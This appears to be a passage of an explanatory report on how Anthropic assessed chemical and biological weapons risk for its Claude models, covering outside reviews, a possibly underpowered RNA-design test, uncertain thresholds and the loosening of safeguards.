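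Anthropic disclosed no outside assessment of chemical and biological risk for the later Claude Mythos 5.1, although it had given outside testers a near-final version to check for other dangers. *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* calls this omission highly concerning. The review agrees that the model probably hadn't reached the threshold for novel weapons, but found that the evaluations might have involved fewer than ten experts, only three of whom gave feedback on chemical weapons.

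The reviewers also suspected that one automated test, which involved modeling and designing RNA sequences, understated what Mythos 5.1 could do. People had two to three hours for the task. The model had two hours of tool use and a limit of one million tokens, the units of text it reads and writes, which would cost about $50. The reviewers estimate that the people had two to ten times the model's resources. Repeating the test with a higher spending limit would show whether the model's score was still rising when it ran out of tokens.

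An outside reviewer who has seen unpublished evidence can still find a developer's risk assessment weak. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* is an example, though it wasn't about biological weapons. It assessed Anthropic's claim that the catastrophic risk from its models automating research was very low. METR had seen material that Anthropic hadn't published, and still found that the report didn't adequately support its conclusion.

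The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee Anthropic, can now demand an outside audit of the company's risk reports but hasn't asked for one, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

### Prudence or a failure to measure

The 2025 decisions can be seen as prudent, and Ho and Berg largely saw Anthropic's that way. A developer can justify a precaution without proof of danger if the possible harm is enormous and the burden is fairly small. Anthropic's new filters blocked a narrow range of dangerous material and at first covered only biological weapons. Starting early also gave the company time to find faults in the filters before it was sure it needed them.

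The same decisions could also be a sign that nobody could measure the thresholds. Anthropic had several numerical cut-offs for Opus 4, but none of them settled whether the model had crossed the threshold. The company said it might remove the protections if the model proved to be below the threshold, but didn't say what result would show that. In less than a year, Anthropic went from being unable to rule out that its leading models had crossed the lower threshold to thinking that one probably had, although no laboratory trial had shown that models significantly helped beginners.

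Both views are right about the lower threshold. The precautions were prudent largely because the tests couldn't show whether a model was dangerous, and waiting for a clear result could have meant acting only after harm was done. The decisions show that the companies were willing to act on uncertain evidence, but they provide little support for the cut-offs.

Anthropic has handled uncertainty differently at the higher threshold than at the lower one. It acted as if Opus 4 had reached the lower threshold because it couldn't rule that out. But it concluded that Mythos 5 had not crossed the higher threshold, which covers novel weapons, even though that judgement had become much less clear. The practical difference was smaller, because gentic.news reports that Anthropic added protective measures for both kinds of weapon anyway. However, its policy's promises about novel weapons apply only if it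 concludes that a model has crossed the threshold, so measures it adds without that conclusion are easier to withdraw. The Next Web reports that Anthropic has already loosened the biology safeguards on one public model this year.

Evidence of real misuse could eventually provide a check that test scores can't. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic sounds alarm on AI models being misused to develop biological weapons* describes a 154-page Anthropic report with case studies of scientific researchers using the company's models to develop such weapons. If this description is accurate, the cases show that some people with scientific training have the motive to do so. To determine how much the models helped, investigators would need to work out what those people could have done without them.
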